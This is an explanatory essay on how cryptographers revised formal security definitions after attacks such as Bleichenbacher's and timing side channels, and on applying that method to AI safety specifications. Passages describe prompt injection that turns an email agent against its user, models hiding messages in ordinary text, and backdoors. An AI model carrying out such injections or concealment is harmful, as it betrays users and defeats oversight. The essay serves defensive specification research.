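# Revising formal AI safety specifications in response to attacks

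## What a formal safety specification says, and how an attack can fall outside it

A formal safety specification states precisely what an AI system must always do or never do, what adversary it must withstand, and what assumptions the guarantee depends on. The adversary is anyone or anything that tries to cause a violation, whether an outside attacker, a user, or the AI model itself. Such specifications are new for AI systems, but cryptographers have written comparable ones since 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali rigorously defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private. According to *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004), the field had only schemes and attacks before then, and the best reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to break it.

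Attacks continued after cryptographers wrote formal definitions of security, and cryptographers have kept revising those definitions as oversights and errors have come to light. Their record of revisions is the longest available to anyone who must write a specification for an AI system and expects people to attack it.

### The parts of a specification

An author first has to settle what kind of object the specification is about. Cryptographers call this the syntax. For example, an encryption scheme is a pair of algorithms, one that turns a key and a message into a ciphertext and one that turns the ciphertext back into the message. This description doesn't require the ciphertext to hide anything. Rogaway advises authors to keep such requirements out of the syntax and to define every measure of quality separately.

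The specification next defines the safety property in a form that lets anyone recognise a violation. It also defines the threat model, which covers what the adversary can see, change and ask for, and how much computation or how many attempts it has. Cryptographers usually combine the property and the threat model into a security game, which has fixed rules and which the adversary wins by violating the property. The adversary's advantage is a number that measures how much better it does than by guessing.

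A specification also includes assumptions. Most guarantees in cryptography depend on some problem being hard, and a standard assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. In their MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) list other kinds of assumptions, such as that only so many parties collude or that a piece of hardware is trustworthy. The proof connects the assumption to the game, usually through a reduction, which shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the supposedly hard problem. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this a win-win, since either the scheme is secure or its attackers have solved a problem that no one else could.

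### A generator that outputs only zeros

Rogaway's example is the pseudorandom generator. Computers often need more random bits than they have, so a generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should pass for random. Syntactically, a generator is any function from n bits to N bits, where N is larger than n. A function that ignores its 100-bit seed and always outputs 200 zeros meets this definition, so it counts as a generator even though it is useless.

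The uselessness shows up in the game. The adversary is an algorithm D, the distinguisher, with a button to press. In game 1, each press draws a fresh 100-bit seed and delivers the generator's output. In game 0, each press delivers 200 truly random bits. D does not know which game it is in. It presses as often as it likes and then outputs 1 if it believes it is in game 1, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

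Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

The subtraction removes the credit for guessing. A distinguisher that always outputs 1 is right every time in game 1, but its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. One that flips a coin has an advantage of ½ − ½ = 0.

Against the all-zeros generator, D presses once and outputs 1 if the string is all zeros. The string is always all zeros in game 1, but in game 0 this happens with probability 2^−200, or about 6 in 10^61. D's advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−200, which is almost exactly 1.

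The definition covers every distinguisher with reasonable resources, so any regularity that a feasible program can spot is a way to win the game. It therefore rules out this generator without mentioning zeros, and nobody had to foresee this fault when writing it. A test for one particular defect, such as a count of ones and zeros, would catch this generator but pass another that always outputs 010101..., which the game also catches.

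The word "reasonable" is needed because no generator could meet a specification that set no limit on computation. A distinguisher could run through all 2^100 seeds, list the outputs, and check whether its string is on the list. The string is always on the list in game 1 and is there with probability at most 2^100/2^200 in game 0, so the advantage is at least 1 − 2^−100 against any generator of this size. But this attack takes about 10^30 steps, which is not a reasonable running time.

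Rogaway describes two ways to set the limit. Under the asymptotic approach, a generator is secure if every polynomial-time distinguisher has an advantage that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the seed gets longer. Concrete security, which he and Mihir Bellare popularised, gives the advantage for stated resources, and the user decides how much is too much. The concrete approach fits objects that come in one size, such as a trained AI model.

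### Attacks from outside the model

A small cipher built on a good generator shows how a proof can hold while the system fails. Two people share a numbered list of secret random seeds. For message number 1, the sender uses the generator to stretch seed 1 into a 200-bit pad, then adds the pad to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Message number 2 uses seed 2, and so on. The message number is a nonce, a value meant to be used only once. In the privacy game, which resembles the one above, the adversary picks messages and numbers, receives either real ciphertexts or random bits, and has to tell which. Rogaway's version of such games has one restriction, that the adversary may not use the same nonce twice.

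The reduction turns any adversary that wins this game with advantage 0.3 into a distinguisher against the generator. The distinguisher presses its button, uses the strings it gets as pads to encrypt the messages the adversary picks, and outputs the adversary's final guess. The adversary sees real ciphertexts if the strings came from the generator, and random bits if the strings were random, since adding a random pad to any message gives a random result. So the distinguisher also has advantage 0.3, which means the generator was not a good one.

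Now the sender's device loses power and starts counting again from 1. As a result, it encrypts two messages, 0110 and 0101, with the same pad, which begins 1100, and sends 1010 and 1001. An eavesdropper who knows the first message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, can add it to the first ciphertext to recover the pad, then read the second message. The reduction is still correct, but the theorem covers only senders who never repeat a number.

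This is an out-of-model attack, one that uses a power or reaches a goal that the specification left out. The restart gave the eavesdropper an extra power. To see how a goal can be left out, suppose the device works properly and an attacker flips the first bit of the ciphertext 1010 in transit. The receiver decrypts the altered ciphertext to 1110, but the sender wrote 0110. The attacker has learned nothing, so privacy is intact, but the message is wrong, and a privacy game doesn't test for that. Practitioners had long wanted privacy and authenticity together. Rogaway recalls that a definition of the combined goal appeared only around 2000, mainly because nobody had noticed that it needed one.

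He also ran into this problem in his own work. In 1995 he and Bellare defined security for protocols that distribute session keys, the short-lived keys for a single conversation. In their game the adversary had to tell a real session key from a random one, and this test had to be its last query. Charles Rackoff then found an example in which the definition was too weak for some applications that later used the key. They traced the fault to the last-query rule and fixed it by dropping the rule.

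Rogaway writes that "definitions always embed a model", so an attack can fall outside any definition by using something its model omits. He points out that the standard model of computation in cryptography leaves out the time real computation takes, the power it uses and the radiation it leaks, all of which an attacker can measure.

Other attacks stay within the definition's rules. When the US National Security Agency released dual counter mode, a scheme for authenticated encryption, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and a second group also broke it right away. He credits the definition, because someone who knows the rules and the security goal can look for attacks that follow the rules and defeat the goal. The scheme was at fault, so the definition did not need to change.

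An attack can also undermine an assumption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) discusses results that Anthropic found with AI and published on November 30, 2026. They concern encryption based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), a leading candidate for resisting attacks by quantum computers. The new quantum attack would need astronomical resources, and it applies to certain structured lattices but not to schemes on unstructured ones. If such an attack became practical, cryptographers would choose larger parameters or a different hard problem, but they would not have to change the definition of secure encryption.

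After an out-of-model attack, the designers of the toy cipher could build a device that never forgets its count, so that the specification's assumption holds again. Or they could write a stronger definition in which the adversary may force a repeat, and then look for a scheme that meets it.

### From ciphers to language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats. A chatbot does this until it has a full answer. An AI agent also outputs code or commands that other software executes, so it can send mail or change files. The agent may read text written by strangers, such as a web page or an email. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text to make the agent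 act against its user.

Most of a specification for these systems is fairly easy to write down. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) reduces the syntax to two algorithms, one that learns a model from data and one that produces a result from a prompt. Its threat model specifies separately whether the adversary can see the model's internals, tamper with the training data, and tamper with what the model reads in use. The safety property is a test, φ, that returns true or false for each result.

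The hardest part of the specification to write is φ. Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for general-purpose systems. In their example, a user asks for the next meeting and an assistant replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but unhelpful. They therefore take φ as given in their framework and reason about everything around it. This is useful for comparing designs, but someone else still has to define φ.

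One way to fill the gap is to study a setting simple enough to define "helpful" and "harmful" exactly. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) does this with zero-sum games between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Advice is helpful if it lets the defender compute her best strategy and harmful if it lets the attacker compute his. The paper assumes the attacker has at least the defender's computing ability and can also do some linear algebra. It proves that, for nearly all such games, an AI giving public advice cannot fully help the defender in every game and also keep the attacker from computing his best strategy in even one. The theorem does not cover an AI that can tell the defender from the attacker, or cases where only the defender holds a secret key. Mattsson and colleagues do not think most real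 interactions are zero-sum, but they chose such games because helpfulness and harm are harder to define elsewhere.

Model specifications and company safety policies are easy to confuse with formal specifications. A model specification, as AI developers commonly use the term, is a natural-language document about how a model should behave. An instruction such as "be honest with users" can guide training and give people grounds to criticise a reply, but careful readers may disagree about whether a particular reply violates it, and there is no game to settle the disagreement. A company's safety policy covers the company's own conduct, such as which tests it runs before a release and who can stop one. A company could follow its policy exactly and still release a model that misbehaves. Neither kind of document has to define the adversary's powers and goals exactly, so it is often unclear whether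 a successful attack broke a rule or found a gap between rules.

### Cryptography as a pattern for AI safety

The cryptographers Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan make the most direct proposal to copy cryptography. They teach its method as a recipe: define the task, model the adversary, define security, build a solution, and prove it secure under an assumption. They propose the same recipe for machine learning, with "trustworthy" in place of "secure". If a proof shows that the goal is impossible, they suggest a weaker definition, a weaker adversary or a new class of assumptions.

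In 2026 the two of them founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. The nonprofit, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, aims for AI that is "safe by design", meaning that designers specify safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment. The founders argue that testing and red-teaming (attacks by hired or friendly testers) find failures but cannot show that a whole class of failures is absent. They point to encryption, which people repeatedly broke and patched until researchers found definitions and built schemes that met them under explicit assumptions.

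That history is slightly oversimplified. Rogaway says that first attempts at a complex definition usually contain poor choices, unexpected consequences or outright bugs, so much of the patching moved from the schemes to the definitions. The founders allow for this. RESI expects definitions and mechanisms to develop together, and impossibility results to force some problems to be reformulated. Goldwasser attributes confidence in cryptography to its ability to survive scrutiny and evolve. Whether the same approach will work for AI is disputed, and the institute has not yet settled the topics of its working groups.

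In his 2025 talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan says cryptography's contribution starts with three questions about an adversary: what access it has, what its goals are, and how its success is measured. But he stresses that the two fields differ, describing cryptography as theory-first, adversarial and maximalist, and AI as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. After a run of attacks on filters and monitors for AI models, he notes that the AI field still has no definition of alignment, the property those defences are supposed to protect.

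The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses cryptography more as a toolkit. Its Alignment Project is an international research fund, launched in 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the fund's two goals as stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that do not try. Its *Information Theory and Cryptography* sets out work for cryptographers on proving limits to what AI systems can hide, reveal or prove about their own behaviour. Theesearch questions include whether a model can conceal messages in ordinary-looking text, and when an inspector can detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what the model does.

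A companion agenda, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, comes closer to RESI's position. It argues that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as observation. UK AISI hopes that formalising some intuitive idea in AI security will do for the subject what entropy did for information theory. Its alignment team plans to find such ideas by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and looking for holes in them. UK AISI expects many of these holes to turn into well-defined problems in existing fields. Some definitions are still missing, and the agenda's first question about backdoors is whether anyone can improve the formal notion of defending against them.

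## How attacks changed the definition of secure encryption

Before 1982, cryptographers answered attacks by revising their schemes, as Rogaway recalls in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012). Later, attacks that measure how long a device takes or how much power it draws more or less forced new definitions of security, as did a weakness in authenticated encryption that surfaced in 2018. The most famous attack, Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 break of a widely used encryption standard, did not force a new definition, because one strong enough to rule it out had been in print for years.

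A revision can change the goal, the adversary's powers, the syntax, or the setting (who holds keys and what else is running at the same time).

### Hiding every part of the message

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Early schemes used a trapdoor function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. The ciphertext for a message m was f(m), and the scheme counted as secure if nobody could recover m from it without the secret.

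Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, raised two objections. The first was that a function can be hard to reverse on random numbers but easy to reverse on English sentences. This applied even to Michael Rabin's scheme, which came with a proof. The scheme encrypts m as m² mod n, the remainder after dividing m² by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can find square roots mod n can also factor n, by squaring a random number and finding a root of the result. Half the time, that root is essentially different from the original number, and the two together reveal the primes.

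But an attacker might have a program that finds roots only when the root is a real message, and real messages are a tiny fraction of all numbers. The program would almost never find a root for the square of a random number, and for the square of a message it would return that same message. Neither result helps to factor n, so the program could decrypt real messages without contradicting the proof.

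The second objection was that f might hide the message as a whole and still reveal parts of it. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) gives the example of an eavesdropper who knows that Alice will tell her broker to buy, sell or hold IBM shares. The eavesdropper can encrypt all three orders with the broker's public key and see which ciphertext matches Alice's. Goldwasser and Micali were thinking of card games over the telephone, where leaking the colour of a card is enough to spoil the game. Richard Lipton had already found problems in the implementation of a published protocol for such games.

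Their definition covers every yes-or-no property of the message that is easy to compute. Suppose a property is true with probability p ≥ ½. Someone who has not seen the ciphertext can be right with probability p by always answering "true". The scheme is secure if seeing the ciphertext never lets a feasible adversary be right with probability above p + ε, for some tiny ε. For example, if 70% of Alice's orders are to buy, an eavesdropper can be right 70% of the time without the ciphertext, so a scheme is insecure if seeing the ciphertext lets her reach 75%. This goal became known as semantic security.

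No scheme that encrypts m as f(m) can meet this definition, because whether f(m) is even is an easily computed property of m, and anyone can read it from the ciphertext. The syntax therefore had to change along with the goal. Encryption became randomized, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali said that nobody had yet broken RSA, the best-known trapdoor scheme, or Rabin's scheme. The closest thing to an attack was Lipton's work on the card game.

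No attack prompted the next revision. According to *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013), the original wording had too many loose quantities (the property, the distribution of messages, and the success probability) to be convenient in proofs. By 1984 Goldwasser and Micali had a simpler game. The adversary names two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it was. It wins if it is right noticeably more than half the time. A scheme passes this game if and only if it is semantically secure.

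### Letting the adversary ask for decryptions

These definitions assume the attacker only eavesdrops, but an attacker can also send the receiver ciphertexts and observe the response. George Davida published the basic attack of this kind on plain RSA in 1982. RSA encrypts m as m^e mod n, where e and n are public. Multiplying that ciphertext by x^e gives a valid encryption of m times x. An attacker who wants m can send the receiver this harmless-looking product, obtain its decryption, and divide by x.

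The same arithmetic lets a competitor alter an encrypted message without reading it. In Shoup's example, Alice submits an encrypted bid to a buyer who will accept the lowest bid. A competitor multiplies her ciphertext by (9/10)^e and submits the result. If Alice bid 1,000, the competitor has bid 900 without learning either number. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if it allows this kind of tampering.

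*Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* (Naor and Yung, 1990) added decryption requests to the security game. The adversary first has any ciphertexts it chooses decrypted. It then loses that access, names two messages, and has to tell which one a new ciphertext encrypts. This was informally called the "lunch-break" attack, after someone who uses the decryption equipment while the staff are out.

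Some schemes with security proofs were already known to fail this test. An efficient scheme by Manuel Blum and Goldwasser was provably as hard for an eavesdropper to break as factoring, but an attacker who could request decryptions could provably break it. The security proof shows how to factor the public modulus n with the help of anyone who can decrypt, so an attacker can use the receiver's decryptions to factor n. Naor and Yung's own scheme encrypts each message under two keys and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the two ciphertexts contain the same message. The receiver checks this proof before decrypting.

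In *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (presented in 1991, published in 1992), Rackoff and Simon objected to the assumption that an attacker can request decryptions only before receiving the target ciphertext. Attackers learn about ciphertexts by behaving like ordinary correspondents, which they can do as easily after the target message is sent as before. Some limit is still unavoidable, because an unrestricted attacker could request the decryption of the target, so their strongest achievable definition lets the attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the target.

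Rackoff and Simon met this definition by assuming that every sender had a key from a trusted centre. Senders signed each message and proved that they knew its contents. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor independently reached the same level of security without giving senders keys, but their scheme was impractical. Shoup roughly calculated that encrypting one short message would take trillions of operations and produce gigabytes of ciphertext.

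The 1991 definition lasted and is now called chosen-ciphertext security. It is equivalent to non-malleability when both are properly formulated, so one security game covers the broker's orders, the auction and Davida's trick.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

Most of the industry ignored this work. According to Shoup, this was because engineers thought that chosen-ciphertext attacks were too hard to mount and that protection added too much overhead. Bleichenbacher explains in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* why the attacks seemed too hard. The usual theory assumed a device that returns complete decryptions, and few real devices do that.

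Bleichenbacher attacked PKCS #1, a standard for padding a message before applying RSA. A correctly formed block starts with two fixed bytes, followed by random padding, a zero byte and the data. SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web traffic, used this format to send the secret from which both sides derived their session keys. If a decrypted block had the wrong format, the server sent an error message. The presence or absence of that message gave him the one bit per request that his attack needed.

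That error message was enough to let an attacker recover the original message. The attacker multiplies the target ciphertext by a known factor, as in Davida's trick, and sends the result to the server. Most attempts fail. When one succeeds, the attacker knows that the disguised message starts with the two fixed bytes, which confines it to a narrow range of numbers. Each success narrows the possibilities for the original message until one value remains. In Bleichenbacher's experiments with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, this took between 300,000 and 2 million chosen ciphertexts. He used his own simulated server, but Hal Finney checked three real SSL servers for him. One verified only the format. Another made further checks but still allowed the attack because it sent different error messages for different faults. The third revealed no information that an attacker could use.

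The 1991 game already allows this attack, because it gives the attacker whole decryptions and the attack needs only single bits. The attack also supports Rackoff and Simon's objection to ending the queries before the attacker sees the target, since here the attacker records the target first and sends the queries afterwards. The definition therefore did not need to change, as the attack broke a scheme, PKCS #1, that had never met it.

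After the attack, people took the definition more seriously. In June 1998 RSA issued a notice, preserved as *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), warning that servers were exposed if they combined the standard with interactive key exchange. Version 2 of PKCS #1 adopted OAEP, a padding method that Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994 with a heuristic argument for chosen-ciphertext security. Shoup remarked that the switch probably should have happened long before. Small changes to SSL could also have stopped the attack, but he pointed out that nobody would make them unless they already suspected the encryption. Also in 1998, he and Ronald Cramer published the first practical scheme with a full proof of chosen-ciphertext security. It required about twice as much computation as ElGamal, a simple scheme that lacks this security.

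Many products, including implementations of SSL's successor, TLS, kept the old format, and variants of the attack continued to work against them. OAEP's design also makes an implementation likely to leak information between decrypting a block and checking its integrity, and an attacker who can see that leak needs far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher did. In the game, decryption returns only a message or a refusal, but an attacker can also measure how long a real server takes to respond and may learn why it refused.

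### What the device gives away

Paul Kocher showed how much an attacker can learn from timing alone. He announced the result in December 1995 in *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS* (Kocher, 1995), while the research was still in progress, to alert people quickly. The full paper followed in 1996.

To decrypt with RSA, a computer raises the ciphertext to a secret power. It typically works through the secret one bit at a time, doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The time this multiplication takes depends on the numbers involved, so an attacker who knows the ciphertexts and the software can work out which ciphertexts would make it slow. If those ciphertexts also take longer to decrypt overall, the bit is probably 1. The attacker then reuses the same measurements for the next bit. The attacker can detect a wrong guess because the predicted and measured times stop correlating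 for later bits.

Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, tested his timing attack on a 120-MHz Pentium running a common cryptographic toolkit. With 250 timings, he expected to distinguish a right guess from a wrong one about 84% of the time, and measured 88.5%. One defense is to make every operation take the same time, but this is difficult because compilers and memory caches introduce timing variations that the programmer didn't write into the code. Random delays only make the attacker collect more data. In Kocher's example, a delay that varies by about a second raises the number of measurements needed from 1,000 to 10 million, which is still too few to be safe. He preferred blinding, where the device multiplies its input by a secret random number and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows what input the device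 is computing on. He did not claim that blinding provably stops every timing attack.

In 1999 Kocher and two colleagues published similar attacks that read a device's power consumption. Chosen-ciphertext security does not protect against either kind, because its game treats the algorithm as what *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2012) calls a black box, with keys, internal computations and randomness all hidden. For several years designers patched individual devices against individual attacks, and new measurements defeated the patches.

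Micali and Reyzin (2003) introduced the first general model of physical observation attacks in *Physically Observable Cryptography*. They argued that no theory of purely abstract computation could protect against these attacks, and that the attacks were practical enough to threaten the relevance of the existing theory. Their revision gave the adversary the new power to measure the computation while it runs.

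This power needs a limit, because an adversary who could learn everything inside the device would simply learn the key. Micali and Reyzin assumed that data leaks only while the device is computing with it, so idle memory stays secret. Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan later let all of memory leak but limited the amount. Kalai and Chen (2011), in *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage*, distinguish four models by combining this choice with whether leakage happens once or continues for as long as the device is in use. Goldwasser had asked in 2009 for a scheme that would survive continual leakage from all of memory. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* achieved this in 2010 for several kinds of scheme, but still limited how much the adversary could learn in each period.

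Finding out whether a particular chip respects any of these limits requires measuring it. *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Kalai and Reyzin, 2019) reports considerable progress over 15 years, including provable defences against some side channels. These attacks added a family of definitions without replacing the chosen-ciphertext game, which designers still use.

### One ciphertext, two messages

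Authenticated encryption is designed to provide privacy and authenticity against outsiders who do not have the key. Facebook used it for a different purpose, verifying abuse reports. Facebook cannot read messages in its end-to-end encrypted chats, so a recipient who reports abuse has to prove what the sender sent. Its mechanism for this, message franking, relied on AES-GCM, a standard authenticated encryption scheme, for images.

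*Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Woodage, 2018) showed that a sender could deliver an abusive image that the recipient could see but not report. The sender prepared a single ciphertext that decrypted to the abusive image under one key and to a harmless image under another.

When a cipher adds a secret pad to the message bit by bit, the same ciphertext always decrypts to different messages under different pads. For example, 1010 decrypts to 0110 with the pad 1100 and to 0101 with the pad 1111. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short checksum that depends on the key, and the receiver rejects a ciphertext whose tag is wrong. In AES-GCM, an attacker cannot feasibly forge a tag without the key, but someone who knows two keys can use simple algebra to build a ciphertext whose tag is valid under both.

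The proofs about AES-GCM remained correct, because the adversary in them neither knows nor chooses the key. But the definition of security did not cover adversaries who do, and it did not require a ciphertext to commit its sender to one key.

In 2017 Grubbs, Jiahui Lu and Ristenpart defined a committing form of authenticated encryption specifically for message franking. In 2021 Julia Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart described ciphertexts that decrypt under thousands of keys. If the keys come from passwords, an attacker can send one such ciphertext to a server and use its response to eliminate thousands of guesses. In 2022, after this and other attacks, Bellare and Viet Tung Hoang, and separately John Chan and Rogaway, published definitions for authenticated encryption in general. In the basic game, the adversary chooses everything, including two different keys, and wins by producing one ciphertext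 that is valid under both. Stronger versions require the ciphertext to fix every input to the encryption, including the message and the nonce.

### Corrections made on paper

Charles Rackoff's counterexample to the 1995 definition of key distribution did not require breaking a deployed system. In practice, an application starts using its session key while other sessions are still being set up, so an attacker may learn something from the key and then continue attacking the protocol. The definition's last-query rule left such attacks out of consideration.

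The same definition had a less visible fault in how it matched sessions. It had to specify which two sessions share a key, because otherwise the adversary could cheat by asking one session for the key it shares with the other. Bellare and Rogaway first matched sessions by comparing their transcripts. In 1995 they required only that some suitable way of matching sessions exist, a choice that Rogaway regretted almost immediately because nobody had a strong intuition for it. They later gave each session an explicit identifier.

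A more recent correction concerns repeated nonces, which broke the toy cipher when its device restarted. Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, writes that nonces repeat "with alarming regularity", as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi encryption. A stronger definition, misuse-resistant authenticated encryption, allows the adversary to force repeats. But it requires the first bit of the ciphertext to depend on the last bit of the message, so a device has to read the whole message before it can output anything. A device with little memory cannot do that for a long video.

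In 2012 Ewan Fleischmann, Christian Forler and Stefan Lucks proposed a compromise definition meant to tolerate repeated nonces and still let encryption start at once. By 2014 a dozen entries in an international competition for new schemes claimed to meet it. Rogaway and three colleagues then found that the definition permits an unexpected attack. An attacker who can get a secret encrypted with text of the attacker's choice in front of it can recover the secret in a few queries. Rogaway considered other faults worse, such as the definition requiring encryption but not decryption to work piece by piece, although the receiver may also be short of memory. The replacement definition, published in 2015, needed a new syntax in which the user decides how to divide the message into segments.

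### Protocols that run alongside others

A protocol can meet its definition when run alone but fail alongside other software, as in Rackoff's example. This problem had also come up in authenticated encryption. Several ways exist to combine a privacy mechanism with an authenticity mechanism and, as Rogaway notes, not all of them work.

Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* proposed a general remedy in 2001, and Michael Backes, Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner developed a similar framework. A definition describes an ideal version of the task, carried out by a trusted party. For secure messaging, the trusted party might be a courier who delivers each message unread and lets the adversary learn only its length. The real protocol has to do the same job over an open network.

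The judge is a program called the environment, which represents everything else in the system. It chooses the messages, sees what arrives, and communicates with the adversary throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every adversary attacking it, there is a simulator attacking the courier such that no feasible environment can tell the two situations apart. Canetti proved that a protocol that passes this test can replace the courier inside any larger system without making that system less secure.

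Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved, also in 2001, that two parties cannot achieve this guarantee for commitments (the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes) without some trusted help, such as a random string that both accept. Rogaway called the approach a particularly important advance, but he found the definitions too long and complex to be clear. He also doubted that they are always stronger than a definition written directly for the task, and he thought that for some tasks the simulator did not match any intuitive idea of security.

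### Whether attacks forced the definitions

Which attacks changed the definition of secure encryption depends partly on what counts as an attack. Davida published an attack on plain RSA, and the chosen-ciphertext definitions came eight and nine years later. If only attacks on systems in use count, side channels are the clearest case of attacks changing the definition. Key commitment is the second clearest, though a specialised definition appeared a year before the attack on Facebook.

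An attack is a reason to rewrite a definition only if the broken scheme satisfied that definition. Bleichenbacher's attack was not such a reason, but it showed that anyone who could read an error message had a power that many engineers had dismissed as theoretical. After an AI system fails, a specification writer could therefore look for a stronger existing definition before writing a new one.

Ruling out all known attacks is only one of Shoup's four tests for a definition. It should also match intuition, stay the same under different natural formulations, and be useful for proving other protocols secure. He thinks usefulness may matter most. It explains the simpler game of 1984 and much of the appeal of universal composability. Neither definition followed from a particular attack, and the table omits both. Delays in the table run from publication of the finding to publication of the revision,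 and a minus sign means the definition came first.

| Finding | Gap | Revision | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor functions reveal partial information (1982) | Goal and syntax | Semantic security, with randomised encryption (1982) | 0 |
| Plain RSA fails if the attacker can request decryptions (1982) | Adversary's powers | Lunch-break definition (1990), then the full version (1991) | 8 to 9 |
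| Rackoff's counterexample on session keys (after the 1995 definition) | Adversary's powers | The test no longer has to be the last query | Not dated |
| Timing reveals secret keys (1995) | Adversary's powers | First general leakage model (2003) | 7½ |
| Bleichenbacher's attack (1998) | None in the 1991 definition, which PKCS #1 did not meet | No new definition; PKCS #1 adopts OAEP | −7 |
| Faults in the 2012 definition of online encryption (2015) | Goal and syntax | New definition with segmented messages (2015) | 0, after the faulty version had stood for 3 |
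| Unreportable images on Facebook (2018) | Goal and adversary's powers | General definitions of committing encryption (2022) | 4, or −1 for message franking alone |

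## Stating the safety property and the threat model

Suppose a company is writing the first specification for an agent that summarises a user's unread email and can send replies. The company wants to guarantee that the agent never leaks private data. Nobody could check this guarantee as stated, because it doesn't specify which data are private, who counts as an outsider, or whether an attacker can only email the user or can also experiment on the model beforehand.

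### Finding something to define

To find goals that nobody has defined, Rogaway recommends looking at practical work that theorists have not yet studied. When he worked at IBM, the security engineers cared a great deal about Kerberos, a system that sets up keys between computers on a network, but none could explain to him what problem it solved. He assumed the problem was real, and it turned out to be session-key distribution.

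Theorists are less reliable guides. Rogaway and Bellare's first paper in this area was mostly about entity authentication, a popular goal in which each of two parties learns that it has just spoken to the other. Rogaway was bothered that this goal seemed nearly pointless, since one party may have left by the time the other knows it was there. A guarantee that the email agent always asks before sending would have a similar weakness if users approve every request without reading it.

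A good definition may not exist for some systems. Mike Dodds, in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), argues that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for most software, including web browsers and word processors. The exceptions include compilers, parsers and cryptographic libraries. Their specifications use fairly simple mathematics, are easy to reason about, describe a clear boundary between the inside and outside of the system, match what designers and users want, and change little when the system changes.

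But software that has no complete specification can still meet a narrow one. The compiler for the Rust programming language guarantees that a safe Rust program will not cause memory errors, whatever else the program does. For the email agent, "writes good summaries" fails most of Dodds's tests. The specification "sends mail only to addresses on this list" passes them, but it covers much less than the company wanted.

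### Separating the goal from the adversary's powers

Rogaway advises authors to specify what the adversary can do separately from what it is trying to achieve. His example is the blockcipher, which scrambles a fixed-size block of data under a secret key. Cryptographers let the adversary ask for the encryption of any blocks it likes, picking each after seeing the previous answers. The adversary wins if it can tell the answers from random, distinct strings, which is easier than the more obvious goal of recovering the key or the data.

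Few real attackers have that much access. Rogaway defends the definition because AES, the standard blockcipher, seems to meet it, designers can build simple and provably good schemes from it, and natural weaker definitions have not proved useful for this. He concludes that for basic components, a simple, pessimistic definition is better than a complex one that may be more realistic.

The first of those grounds does not apply to language models. Villa and colleagues note that models trained to resist attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who exploit their architecture and internals, so perhaps no model would meet a very pessimistic definition. A pessimistic definition is more practical for the small pieces of ordinary software around the model. For example, when the company specifies the code that releases outgoing mail, it could assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes.

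Even a pessimistic definition has to exclude adversary wins that no design could prevent. The session-key game, for example, does not count a win if the adversary tests a session whose key it could get by asking either end directly. Rogaway describes this as a common pattern, in which the definition allows the unavoidable leak and requires that nothing significant leaks beyond it. An email agent whose user tells it to send a payslip to the bank has to reveal the payslip to the bank, so the property should be that outsiders learn nothing beyond what the user chose to send them.

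### Measuring the cost of an attack

A trained model, like a blockcipher, comes in only one size, so a concrete statement suits it better than an asymptotic one. But a concrete definition doesn't set a threshold for calling a model secure, so the company has to choose which resources to count and how large an advantage it can accept.

Villa and colleagues suggest a suitable measure for prompt injection, the number of prompts an attacker needs to succeed. They estimate the probability p that a given attack works, which gives an average of about 1/p prompts. Researchers usually report an attack success rate instead, the percentage of prompts in a benchmark that produced a harmful response, but an attacker needs only one success. An attack that works 1% of the time takes 100 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 and a 95%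 chance within 300, and sending 300 emails is cheap. Villa and colleagues also consider the turns of conversation, the running time and the difficulty of writing the malicious text.

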